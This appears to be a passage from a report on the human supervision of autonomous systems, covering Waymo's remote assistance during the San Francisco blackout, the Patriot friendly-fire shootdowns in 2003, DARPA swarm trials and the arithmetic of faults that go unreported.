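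A stoppage is a stop of at least two minutes in which the car could not proceed without outside help. Waymo says the total includes stops caused by ordinary congestion, and that without an expert review it cannot always tell whether a car needed help. More than 96 percent ended when the car drove on by itself. In the rest, someone had to retrieve the car manually, which SFCTA says happened at least 63 times. Dividing the stoppages by the 7,000 crossings would not give a failure rate, since many stoppages were unrelated to a signal and some of the crossings probably followed a long wait.

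At first Waymo did not want to publish these numbers. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that a Waymo representative cited trade secrets when officials asked for them on 9 January. The company released the total three weeks later, but did not disclose where the cars stood still or for how long.

The stopped cars delayed emergency services at least three times. Besides the car at the substation, one held up the ambulance for 40 minutes, and another fully blocked a street that firefighters needed to reach an active fire. The city had twice messaged driverless-car companies to avoid that area. City buses and trams also got stuck, one of them for 41 minutes. The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday. SFMTA considers this an undercount because staff had more urgent work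 than filling in reports.

The blackout also overloaded Waymo's hotline for emergency services. Between about 15:00 and 20:00, dispatchers called it 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The dispatchers were also handling about 40 percent more emergency calls than on an average day. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the mayor, Daniel Lurie, eventually called Waymo's chief executive and asked him to get the cars off the road.

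Philip Koopman, a driverless-car safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure", because Waymo could not help so many cars at once. He thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as the cars began having trouble, and asked what would have happened in an earthquake.

The timeline supports much of this criticism. Waymo says its cars had no notable problems in the first hours, but one was already in the firefighters' way at 14:20. Waymo suspended the service nearly an hour after requests surged. Its managers told the city hearing that they had wanted passengers to finish their trips, and that the power company had been too optimistic about when power would return.

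However, suspending the service earlier would not have solved everything. Reports to the city peaked after 18:00, when the service had already stopped, because the cars still had to get off the streets. Software also contributed, since it determined when a car requested confirmation and what the car did while waiting. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that Waymo's Sam Cooper admitted at the hearing that the company "did not perform well" in communicating with the city. Communication had also failed during an emergency in June 2025, when dispatchers called the same hotline five times without an effective response and the mayor had to send a text message.

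### How Waymo staffs its remote assistance

Waymo's cars rely on remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere gives advice while the car keeps driving itself. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that these assistants, called agents, wait in a pool instead of watching particular cars. An agent answers one request, usually within seconds, and returns to the pool. Requests range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. A more experienced team in the United States handles collisions and talks to the police.

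As of 17 February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any given time for its fleet of 3,000 cars. That is about 43 cars per agent, but this ratio doesn't show how many cars an agent could supervise, because some cars are parked and most need no help at a given moment. Keeping 70 agents on duty around the clock provides 11,760 hours of work a week, or at most about 1.8 minutes for each of Waymo's 400,000 weekly trips.

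These figures make long waits during the blackout harder to explain. If all 829 cars had asked for help at once and each answer had taken 30 seconds, 70 agents could have answered every car in about six minutes. Longer waits would mean that cars asked repeatedly, answers took longer, or many agents were busy with other cities or lacked the right certification. Waymo has not published how many requests the cars made or how many agents were working that evening.

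The same gap exists across the industry. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven companies how their remote assistance works. The published replies include *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), from a driverless-truck company, and a long letter from Waymo. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven refused to disclose how often their assistants intervene. Motional, one of the seven, did say that unusual stationary obstacles now cause about 6 percent of its requests, down from 90 percent in 2022, but that share doesn't show how many requests there are.

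In its letter, Waymo treats the frequency of requests as a trade secret, but says that requests per mile have fallen considerably and that the cars resolve the vast majority of their questions before an agent answers. If so, the number of requests overstates the agents' work. To judge how the crew would cope with another blackout, an outsider needs to know how many requests still need a person to answer, how long each takes, and how both change in an emergency.

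Markey's office pays more attention to transmission delay, which averaged about 100 to 300 milliseconds one way. This delay matters a good deal for remote driving but very little for a car waiting in a queue, since a 20-minute wait is 4,800 times as long as the 250 milliseconds Waymo reports for its agents in the Philippines. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* reports that Markey has asked federal safety officials to investigate and plans legislation.

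At the city hearing in March, Waymo still put the number of agents at about 70 and declined to say when it would increase its capacity. Its fleet has since grown. Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* put it at roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026 and relayed a report, based on unnamed sources, that Waymo plans to reach 20,000 by the end of 2027. To keep 43 cars per agent with a fleet that size, Waymo would need about 470 agents on duty. It may need fewer on a normal day if the cars request help less often, but a larger fleet can also produce a larger surge of requests.

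### When the assistant gives the wrong answer

Even without a queue, a correct request for help can get a wrong answer. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, describes such a case in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. Texas law requires traffic to stop for such a bus. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

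The car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The car drove on past the bus, whose stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the bus, and nobody crashed. The findings are preliminary, and the NTSB has not yet determined the cause.

Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo traced earlier incidents of its cars passing school buses to a software problem that could make a car stop for a bus and then drive on. In January, by contrast, the car stopped, detected its own uncertainty and sent the right query, so a test that measured only whether cars asked for help when they should would have counted this as a success.

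All seven companies told Markey that their cars would reject dangerous advice. His office thinks the school-bus case casts doubt on this, and asks whether the agent held a US driving licence or saw an outdated picture. An outdated picture seems unlikely if the delay was a fraction of a second, because the stop arms were out throughout the exchange. A more basic problem is that the car could not rely on its own sensors to check the answer, as it can when checking a suggested path for obstacles, because it had requested help with a fact its own system was uncertain about. To catch the agent's mistake, it would have needed an independent check, such as a second agent or a rule to remain stopped when its own estimate strongly contradicts the answer.

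### Remedies and the risks they bring

A company that recognises a surge early can do more about it. Waymo has added an internal alert that goes off when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. In the queue example, requests jump from 10 to 40 a minute, so a simple threshold could detect the change within a minute or two. The table shows how the timing of a response affects the backlog.

| Response to the 20-minute surge | Largest backlog | Longest wait | Time to clear after the surge |
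|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 20 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Ten extra assistants after 10 minutes | 200 | 5 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Ten extra assistants after 20 minutes | 400 | 10 minutes | 13 minutes |
| After 10 minutes, an instruction to the cars that cuts requests to the normal rate | 200 | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |

Waymo can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context and reduces their requests for confirmation. This needs no extra staff, and a car that doesn't request confirmation can't get stuck waiting for an answer. But some of these checks may have been catching mistakes. Suppose cars request confirmation at 2,000 dark junctions, and at 1 percent of them it would be wrong to go. If the assistants catch nine in ten of these errors, two remain. If the cars stop requesting confirmation, all 20 remain. The company's figures would show a large drop in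 requests, although the cars would be making ten times as many mistakes and reporting none of them.

A fall in requests per mile, such as Waymo describes, may therefore mean that the cars have become better at driving or that they request help less often when they are wrong. To find out which, the company has to check a sample of the junctions that cars crossed without requesting help, and compare the error rate with the rate before requests fell.

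**Triage.** Assistants can answer requests by urgency rather than in order of arrival. Waymo told the city hearing that it had created such a system for operational problems. In the queue example, if 5 percent of requests are urgent and assistants always take those first, an urgent request waits a few seconds for the next free assistant, and the longest wait for other requests rises by about half a minute.

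Triage works only if the system knows which requests are urgent. A car may not detect that an ambulance is stuck behind it. In San Francisco the dispatchers knew, but they were waiting on a separate hotline. Triage would have helped the ambulance only if someone had answered that hotline and could move the car to the front of the queue. Urgency also depends on the other cars, since freeing the one at the head of a jam may release several behind it. Smith warns that a company may miss this if it treats each car as independent.

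**Reserve staff.** Zoox, another robotaxi company, says in its reply to Markey that it monitors how busy its assistants are and, if necessary, calls in more, moves work to another centre or reduces the number of available cars. Waymo also says it can deploy extra agents. In the queue example, ten more assistants would prevent any backlog if they were on duty from the start, but on a normal day the crew of 20 would be busy only a quarter of the time. If the extra staff are on call instead, they may arrive too late or be out of practice. Tired or hurried assistants may also make more mistakes like those in Austin.

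A reserve shared between cities is cheaper, but it fails if several cities need it at once. It also depends on a working network. Smith notes that if the blackout had cut off wireless communication, assistants could not have reached the cars, however many were available.

If 400 waiting requests concern the same 40 junctions, group commands let the ten assistants answer once for each junction and finish in two minutes. Waymo can now send an instruction to its whole fleet. Wang (2026) reports in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* that, according to Waymo manager Chinmay Jain, cars at dark traffic lights in a regional outage "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance".

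One wrong group command can affect every car that receives it. If assistants answer 400 requests separately and make a mistake in 1 percent of them, about four cars get a wrong answer. A single command with the same error rate usually causes no mistakes, but one time in a hundred it misdirects all 400 cars. The same command may also not suit every junction. In the blackout, police directed traffic by hand at some junctions, where an instruction to treat every junction as a four-way stop could have been wrong. The company could send the command to a few cars first, or let each car reject it if its sensors show conditions that conflict with it, though every rejection may create another request.

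The fire near Grant Avenue also shows that a group command has to reach the cars and take effect. The city sent its first message to avoid the area at 17:32. At 17:53 a dispatcher was still on hold, trying to get a car removed.

A car that receives no answer can pull over by itself and wait, which limits the harm caused by a queue of calls. Engineers call this stable, stopped state a minimal risk condition. Interiano writes that if an assistant fails to respond, an Aurora truck would make a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway. Motional, Nuro, Waymo and Zoox describe similar fallbacks for a lost connection.

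Stopping is not always safe. A spacecraft can often shut down and wait for instructions, but a car that stops in a junction may block an ambulance. Smith argues that a car has not reached a minimal risk condition if it merely pauses in an active lane, where a human driver would not. Markey's office also questions whether the cars can always pull over without guidance. Two companies have prepared for cases in which they can't. Tesla's operators can, as a last resort, drive a stuck car remotely at up to 10 miles an hour. Waymo has a tool for moving a car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles an hour. As of February 2026, it had used the tool only in training. Both methods need a working connection and a free operator, which may be scarce in a large emergency.

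Hundreds of cars pulling over at once also need somewhere to stop, and any that cannot restart must wait for a retrieval crew. If ten crews each need 45 minutes per car, they can collect 63 cars in a little over five hours. If a software fault or a network failure left all 829 cars unable to restart, the same crews would need more than 60 hours. SFMTA wants regulators to require emergency plans that grow with fleet size, and warns that stopped cars could block evacuation routes after an earthquake.

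## Adjusting supervision for combat

Besides the risk of deliberate surges in calls, combat makes each machine harder to supervise. Each machine needs attention more often because the enemy damages it, blocks its route or disrupts its plan. Each call takes longer because the operator has to work out whether the enemy caused the problem and may have to authorise the use of force. But the operator has less time for some decisions than in peacetime, because a missile can arrive within a minute.

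Suppose combat cuts a machine's neglect time from nine minutes to three and raises its interaction time from 1 minute to 1.5. The basic formula then gives

fan-out = 3/1.5 + 1 = 3

instead of 10. The shorter neglect time does most of the damage. By itself it would reduce the fan-out to 4, while the longer interaction time alone would reduce it only to 7.

An operator who kept all ten machines would gain little over keeping three. If calls come at random, as in the earlier queue model, an average of two of the ten would be working, and a machine that called for help would wait more than ten minutes. With three machines, an average of 1.6 would be working, and a machine that called would wait just over a minute.

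### Telling damage from an ordinary fault

Much of the extra interaction time goes on diagnosis, because enemy action and ordinary faults can look the same on the operator's display.

| What the operator sees | Ordinary cause | Enemy cause | What may tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| A machine goes silent | Radio fault, or a building in the way | Jamming, or the machine is destroyed | Whether its neighbours went silent at the same moment |
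| Its reported position jumps | Faulty GPS receiver | False GPS signals | Motion sensors or a camera, which don't depend on GPS |
| It comes back early | Low battery | Damage | A reason sent before it turned back |
| A target appears where none should be | Radar noise or interference | A decoy | A different type of sensor |

The best response to a symptom, such as a drone going silent, may change when fighting starts. In peacetime, the operator can simply wait if nearly every silent drone has flown behind a building and will reconnect within minutes. But if most drones that go silent in battle have been destroyed, an operator who waits is relying on drones that are probably gone.

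An enemy can also waste the operator's time with false alarms. If decoys cause two false alarms for every real one, and each takes half a minute to dismiss, interaction time rises from 1.5 to 2.5 minutes and the fan-out drops from 3 to 2.2.

### Patriot's two modes

The US Army's Patriot air-defence system shows how supervision by exception can go wrong in war. Its radar detects aircraft and missiles, its computer classifies each track (the radar's record of one moving object), and a small crew oversees the launch of interceptor missiles. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, which is supervision by consent. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, which is supervision by exception.

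*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a system that the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at much lower altitudes, where there are many more objects and the computer is more likely to misidentify one. Hawley, an Army Research Laboratory psychologist who began studying Patriot in the late 1970s, objects that the automatic mode is nearly all-or-nothing, with few points at which operators can influence an engagement.

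When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. In the Gulf War of 1991, crews used that mode against Iraqi Scud ballistic missiles, because intercepting one is too fast and complex for a person to control step by step. Anecdotal reports described near misses with friendly aircraft, but Patriot hit none, and the Army was confident in the system after the war. The Army then reduced the crews' training and experience. In 1992, Hawley drafted a paper warning about the risks of relying on automatic mode, but he couldn't persuade the people developing the system and its training.

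### The loss of the Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. As it began to descend, a Patriot battery mistook it for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and shot it down. The pilot and navigator died instantly.

The aircraft carried IFF (identification friend or foe) equipment, which should have answered the battery's query with a coded reply. The British Board of Inquiry concluded that this equipment had a fault and that the crew did not know. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the inquiry, ground staff tested the encrypted mode, Mode 4, before the engines started, and it worked. A British missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft reported no fault. But the Board found no firm evidence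 that the Tornado answered any queries during its mission.

The navigator had checked the switches at the right times, and the Board ruled out that he had turned the equipment off. It thought a power failure was the most likely cause, and found that some power failures might not show up in the cockpit. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, a warning light should have come on, but the same power failure had disabled it. Crews had procedures for flying with a failed IFF, but could follow them only if they knew it had failed.

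The battery also lacked ways to catch the mistake. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so it could reach its battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The crew could not see the wider air picture, which might have shown that the track was a friendly aircraft. They had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft in Iraq used. The Board thought the missing codes made the accident more likely. But if the power failure had completely disabled the Tornado's IFF, it would not have answered a Mode 1 query either.

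Patriot's computer classified the track by its flight path and other characteristics, including the missing reply. Its criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, and a Tornado descending towards its base met them. The Board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

A missing IFF reply is weak evidence of an enemy when most of the traffic is friendly. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the war, and Patriot units engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles. If IFF had failed on one sortie in 1,000, 41 friendly flights would have been silent, making up more than four in five of the silent objects. Patriot units would have had to rely mostly on the other criteria to tell friendly aircraft from enemy missiles.

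The Board says the crew had about one minute to decide, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, says they had less than ten seconds. Neither explains the difference, but the Board's figure may cover the whole time available and Hawley's only the final decision. The time available mattered because the Board thought that if the crew had held fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

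The Board found that the crew had followed the rules for self-defence. The US investigation agreed and found no negligence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). In the British account, the crew decided to fire, so requiring a person's approval would not by itself have saved the aircraft. The crew had little information that the computer lacked, and the Army had trained them to trust the computer.

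### The F/A-18 and the false track

After the Tornado was lost, commanders told some Patriot units to keep their launchers on standby. The system could then stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. According to Hawley, commanders apparently wanted a second look before each shot.

Patriot's errors soon also endangered its own crews. FlightGlobal reports that on 25 March a US F-16 fired on a Patriot radar that had targeted it. In a 2004 article in the AI Incident Database, a reporter who was with the battery said operators saw incoming missiles on their screens, some of which did not exist, and wondered which were real.

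On 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their carrier when Patriot reported a ballistic missile. The tactical director, who supervised several batteries from the battalion's command post, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says the director meant only to prepare for a possible launch. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The director either did not know about the mode or forgot it under pressure. The interceptor destroyed one of the jets and killed its pilot.

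The standby order was meant to add a human decision before each shot, but making a launcher ready also authorised it to fire, so one command covered both decisions. An operator who must be able to prepare a launcher without firing it needs separate controls for the two actions and a display that shows what the next command will do.

Accounts differ on what the computer got wrong. According to US Central Command, cited in a press report in the AI Incident Database, both the battery and the command post mistook the jet's path for a missile's. Hawley also called the case a misclassification in his 2007 report, but in his 2017 account he wrote that the missile track was false and came from electromagnetic interference. In that account, the interceptor flew towards the nonexistent missile, switched on its seeker and found the F/A-18. The difference affects the remedy, because better IFF could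 have identified a misclassified jet but could not have removed a false track.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director because he could have ended the engagement after the launch. Hawley thinks the board judged him in hindsight, since the crews had done what their training and commanders encouraged.

### What the investigators blamed

US Patriot units made 11 engagements in the war, two of which (18 percent) were against friendly aircraft. The other nine were against ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, reports that these were all the ballistic missiles that threatened the areas the units were defending. It counted eight of the nine engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success.

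The Defense Science Board estimated that the roughly 60 Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. At that volume, even a very low error rate produces accidents. A system that mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile once in every million observations would make that mistake twice in two million.

The Defense Science Board found three main weaknesses. Mode 4 IFF performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Air-defence systems also shared too little information, so a battery could be "very much alone". Finally, Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, but in this war friendly sorties outnumbered missile engagements by more than 4,000 to 1. The board recommended more operator control, supported by new software, displays and training.

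In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked the Army Research Laboratory how crews could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley and his colleagues read the investigation reports, interviewed staff and watched crews at work. They found that operational tests had already shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft, but developers had not fully fixed the problem and crew training did not cover it. Crews learned fixed drills for reacting quickly and engaging early, but had little practice in questioning the computer.

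Hawley wrote most of the published analysis of the crews' behaviour, and he had been warning about these problems for a decade, so he is not a neutral source. But the Defense Science Board and the British inquiry also criticised the training for teaching crews to trust the system. None of these studies could separate the effect of the automatic mode from the effects of poor training, faulty IFF and missing communications, because two accidents are too few to do so.

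The problems also outlasted the war. In 2006, the Army tested new software designed to fix many of them, but Hawley reports that simulated friendly-fire incidents, and the conditions that lead to them, were still too frequent, partly because the crews had not reached the expected standard before the test. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes a later control called Weapon Safe, which requires the operator to consent explicitly to each engagement and avoids the drawbacks of putting launchers on standby. Units could also get better training equipment, but the Army did little to change how they trained.

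### One commander and a hundred robots

Patriot's operators had to judge a few tracks correctly, whereas drone operators may have to direct dozens of machines. The largest trials of directing many machines took place in OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA, which considered teams of up to 250 air and ground robots.

*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) reports on one team's work in the final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021. Small drones and wheeled robots searched a mock town for printed tags that stood for civilians, enemy fighters and explosives. Some tags had a Bluetooth device that could disable a robot. The commander worked in a room without a view of the robots and wore a virtual-reality headset that showed them on a three-dimensional map.

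The commander chose a tactic, such as surveying a building, instead of steering the robots. The software assigned nearby robots that had suitable cameras, and each robot planned its own route. Oregon State University quotes Adams comparing this to a quarterback who picks a play and makes minor adjustments to it. The team had also prepared mission plans that could launch many tactics with a single command.

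The researchers estimated the commander's workload every five seconds from heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and noise. They treated an estimate of 60 or more on a 100-point scale as overload.

| Period | Estimates in overload |
|---|---|
| All 12 recorded shifts | 377 of 12,181 (3%) |
| First 35 minutes of a mass launch on 16 November | 70 of 432 (16%) |
| Rest of that shift | 57 of 1,216 (5%) |
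| Shift with network failures on 17 November | 76 of 1,250 (6%) |

The average workload does not show the periods that would matter most in combat. On 16 November, the team launched as many robots as possible at once to impress visitors, and the robots got in each other's way. Commanders usually waited for the robots to sort this out, but that day the commander started intervening early. The workload peaked as the commander tried to find out which robots were still blocked and why others were coming back. Drones returned automatically both after finishing a task and after a tag had put them out of action, so a return could mean either success or loss. A message giving the reason for each return would have made the difference clear.

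Failures taxed the commander more than the number of robots did. The longest overload of the exercise came the next day and lasted four minutes and 15 seconds, as the network kept failing while the commander tried to give orders to a simulated team of only 30 robots. Later in that shift, in strong wind, drones of one type began falling from the sky. The display was not receiving their positions, so the commander could not call back the rest of that type until the data returned.

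Both commanders found it stressful to pick individual robots. The team was mixing real and simulated robots, and the software would assign either kind to a task. When only the simulated ones were supposed to move, the commander had to select them by hand, because launching a real drone by mistake could have injured staff on the ground. One commander reported feeling "red lined" when they had to give detailed orders continually and couldn't trust the automatic assignment.

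Adams and colleagues answer their title's question with a yes. They show that a highly trained person can launch and direct a very large team, but the result has limits as a guide to combat:

- Both commanders had helped develop the system, and had worked on it for four years.
- The figure of 100 usually counts different robots used during a shift. On 16 November, 74 real robots took part in the first 35 minutes, and the shift's total of 103 included simulated ones. The commander had more than 100 robots assigned at one time on 17 November, but they were all simulated and could not block one another.
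- Other people changed batteries, watched for safety and revived robots that tags had put out of action. A team leader sometimes told the commander what to do next.
- The researchers could not measure visual workload and used a value from a model of a different task. The commanders usually rated their own workload lower than the estimates, which stress may have inflated.

The study also did not compare mission results across team sizes, so it does not establish a fan-out.

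DARPA's underground robot competition involved no combat, but it is a useful comparison. *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021) describes a team that designed its robots to need very little human help and to send their findings straight to the organisers. In the first field event, the supervisor noticed that the robots sometimes reported the wrong type or location for an object. The team then gave the supervisor more control. The supervisor's workload rose substantially as the fleet grew, until improvements to the display reduced it.

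### Measured ratios and claimed ones

Claims about how many drones one person can direct rest on very different kinds of evidence.

| Programme | Machines per person | What the number represents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary US military drones, as DARPA described them in 2019 | One at most | Existing practice |
| CODE, a DARPA programme for cooperating aircraft | Several | A demonstration |
| OFFSET, Adams and colleagues | 74 real, or over 100 with simulated robots | A field trial with workload estimates |
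| OFFSET, the RISE system | More than 150 | The goal of a field trial |

The first two rows come from DARPA's own account, as reported in *GURU* (2026), a paper on software for supervising teams of machines. In the CODE trials, one commander supervised several aircraft, sometimes with communications switched off and GPS unavailable. The RISE figure comes from *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*. The developers wanted to learn whether one operator could command that many vehicles.

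None of these ratios comes from a war. A commander in Ukraine, for example, would face an enemy who adapts to the drones and tries to find the people controlling them. Before using any ratio to plan a combat unit, a buyer should ask how many machines were active at once, how many had failed, and how many other people were helping. If one commander directs 100 drones with help from 19 other people, the unit has five drones per person.

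### What a commander can change

The simplest adjustment is to give each operator fewer machines. In the example at the start of this section, a unit with 30 machines needs three operators in peacetime and ten in combat. The seven extra operators must already be trained when fighting starts, or the unit has to leave 21 machines on the ground. Launching in stages requires fewer resources. The OFFSET team normally divided the town into regions and launched the robots for each one separately. This reduced the risk of collisions, but it takes longer to get every machine into position.

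Commanders can also authorise behaviour in advance, so that machines call less often. If this removes half the calls in the example, neglect time doubles to six minutes and the fan-out rises from 3 to 5. However, the authorisation may cover more than anyone intended. Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were in effect an advance authorisation, and they were broad enough to include a descending Tornado. Limits on place, time and type of target make such mistakes less likely, but machines call more often when the battle moves outside those limits.

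Every machine also needs a default for when it loses its link, because nobody can give it one afterwards.

| Default | When it works well | Cost in combat |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the task | The plan is still valid | Nobody can call the machine off if the situation changes |
| Return to base | The machine has a radio fault | Jamming can send the whole fleet home |
| Wait in place | The interruption is short | The machine uses up its battery and is an easy target |
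| Land or stop | Flying on would endanger people | The enemy may capture the machine |

Returning to base can be dangerous, as the Tornado shows, even though it seems the safest choice. A damaged aircraft without a working IFF cannot identify itself to its own side's air defences as it flies home. The Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors for crewed aircraft, and drones that return automatically would need something similar. Many drones returning at once can also crowd the landing area, which is another reason not to give a whole fleet the same default.

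A machine that needs a person's approval to use force cannot fire when it loses its link to that person, so an enemy could disarm it by jamming the link. Allowing it to fire without a link removes that weakness, but then no one could stop a mistake. A compromise is to let a disconnected machine move, observe and avoid threats, but not attack new targets.

Finally, a commander can switch from exception to consent for decisions that could kill someone. The choice of mode should depend on something the computer's classification cannot affect, such as whether other sensors have detected an attack or how many friendly aircraft are nearby. Hawley's early research found automatic mode unsuitable against aircraft, which supports requiring consent for anything that might be one. But if Patriot stayed in automatic mode for ballistic missiles because they are fast, the computer would still decide which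 tracks needed consent. In 2003, it put the Tornado in one missile category and reported a ballistic missile before the F/A-18 was hit, so neither case would reliably have reached an operator as a possible aircraft.

### When there is no time to ask

Hawley criticizes Patriot but accepts that some attacks require automatic firing. Suppose 12 missiles arrive in the same minute and an operator needs ten seconds to judge each one. The operator can approve only six interceptions, and the other six missiles get through. Adding operators helps only if each can work on separate tracks with the same information. Operators who distrust the system and intervene too often can cause the same delay.

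Whether requiring operator consent before firing does more good than harm depends on how many missiles arrive and how much friendly traffic there is. Suppose consent prevents half of all mistaken shots but causes the defenders to miss one missile in ten. In a war like the one in 2003, with two mistaken shots and nine missiles, requiring consent would save one aircraft and let about one missile through. With ten times as many missiles and the same friendly traffic, it would still save one aircraft but let nine missiles through. The Defense Science Board expected future wars to be harder, with aircraft and missiles attacking together, and still recommended more operator control. In such a war, firing automatically at everything would endanger more friendly aircraft, but operators would not have time to approve every shot.

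More control also helps only if the operator has knowledge that the computer lacks. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado may have had a minute to decide, but they had no wider air picture, and their training had not focused on spotting false alarms. An extra button would have helped them little, but a working data link to other radars, or a practised habit of asking why the computer had classified a track as hostile, might have changed their decision. Hawley argues that a highly automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, whatever mode it is set to. Friendly fire from ships and missile batteries did not end with Patriot's software updates. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a Navy F/A-18.

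Requiring permission to fire can also be too restrictive. After the second shootdown, the US Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, withdrew the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. They then needed specific permission for each engagement, which Hawley says often takes longer to get than the time available to intercept a ballistic missile. In his view, this effectively took Patriot out of the war. No more ballistic missiles came within Patriot's range, so the rule was never tested against one.

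## What happens when a fault goes unreported

The crew of the British Tornado did not know that their IFF had failed. Five things can keep a fault hidden from the person who needs to know about it.

| Cause of silence | Example |
|---|---|
| No check exists for the fault | A driverless car misses a pedestrian while all its temperatures, voltages and timers are normal |
| The fault stays below the alarm threshold | A sensor drifts so slowly that an adapting model follows it |
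| The checker shares the fault | The power failure that probably disabled the Tornado's IFF reportedly disabled its warning light too |
| The warning does not arrive | Wind halts the antenna that should have received Deep Space 1's tone |
| Someone knows, but not the person now on duty | A technician restarts a faulty radio and goes home without telling the next shift |

An operator cannot tell these causes apart just by looking at a machine that reports no fault, but they leave different evidence. If a warning didn't reach the right person, or one shift didn't tell the next, the fault is usually in a log or someone remembers it. The logs look normal if no check exists, the fault is too small for a check to detect, or the check has also failed, so reading them more carefully won't help.

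Even a large fault can stay below an alarm's threshold if it is intermittent. If an alarm needs three abnormal readings in a row, a loose connector that repeatedly produces two abnormal readings and then a normal one will never trigger it, although two-thirds of the readings are wrong.

A warning can also get lost without leaving a trace on the machine. If the machine sends each warning once and doesn't wait for an acknowledgement, its log will show that it reported the fault even if the warning never arrived. An engineer who later reads that log may conclude that the operator ignored the warning.

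Knowledge of a fault can disappear as shifts change. Suppose a control room has three shifts a day, and each shift tells the next about a known fault 95 percent of the time. After a week, or 21 handovers, the chance that every shift has passed on the information is 0.95²¹, or about 34 percent. If one hasn't, the people on duty may have to discover the fault again.

Each step can work well and still leave many faults unreported. Suppose engineers have built checks for 95 percent of faults, 90 percent of those faults are large enough to trip the check, and the check is still working in 98 percent of those cases. The warning then arrives 97 percent of the time, and the person on duty hears about it 90 percent of the time:

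0.95 × 0.90 × 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.90 = 0.73

The machine's detection coverage is 84 percent, the product of the first three figures, but the person on duty knows about only 73 percent of the faults. Building a check for every fault would raise that 73 percent to 77 percent, while perfect handovers would raise it to 81 percent.

### How the harm builds up

Unreported faults last longer than reported ones, so they accumulate. Suppose a fleet of 1,000 machines develops 20 faults a day. The machines report 18 of them, and technicians fix each of those within an hour. Nobody notices the other two for 30 days. The average number of faulty machines is the number of new faults a day multiplied by how many days each one lasts:

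reported faults: 18 × 1/24 = 0.75 machines

unreported faults: 2 × 30 = 60 machines

The checks detect 90 percent of faults, yet almost 99 percent of the machines that are faulty at any moment have reported nothing.

The damage those 60 machines do depends on the fault. A stopped warehouse robot loses another day's work each day. A fault in backup equipment may do no harm until someone needs the backup. Suppose that happens at random, once every 100 days on average. If a fault then stays hidden for 30 days, there is a 26 percent chance that someone will need the backup during that time.

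When a faulty machine reports no fault, operators can add to the harm by giving it more work or using its readings to judge other machines. A robot that has lost track of its position without reporting it can pass errors to every robot that uses its map, and the operator may then look for faults in the wrong machines.

### Why operators notice late

An operator can discover a silent failure only through its effects, such as a late delivery or an odd movement, and most of those also have harmless explanations. How quickly the operator suspects a fault therefore depends partly on how often the machine has failed before.

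Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of a fault in the next shift, after n fault-free shifts, as 1/(n + 2). Suppose each odd reading is 20 times as likely when the machine is faulty as when it is healthy, and the readings are independent. The table shows the probability an operator should then assign to a fault.

| | After 8 shifts without a fault | After 998 shifts without a fault |
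|---|---|---|
| Before any odd reading | 10% | 0.1% |
| After one odd reading | 69% | 2% |
| After two | 98% | 29% |
| After three | Over 99% | 89% |

One odd reading is enough to make a fault the more likely explanation in the new machine, but it takes three in the machine that has run well for 998 shifts. The fault continues to do damage while those readings accumulate.

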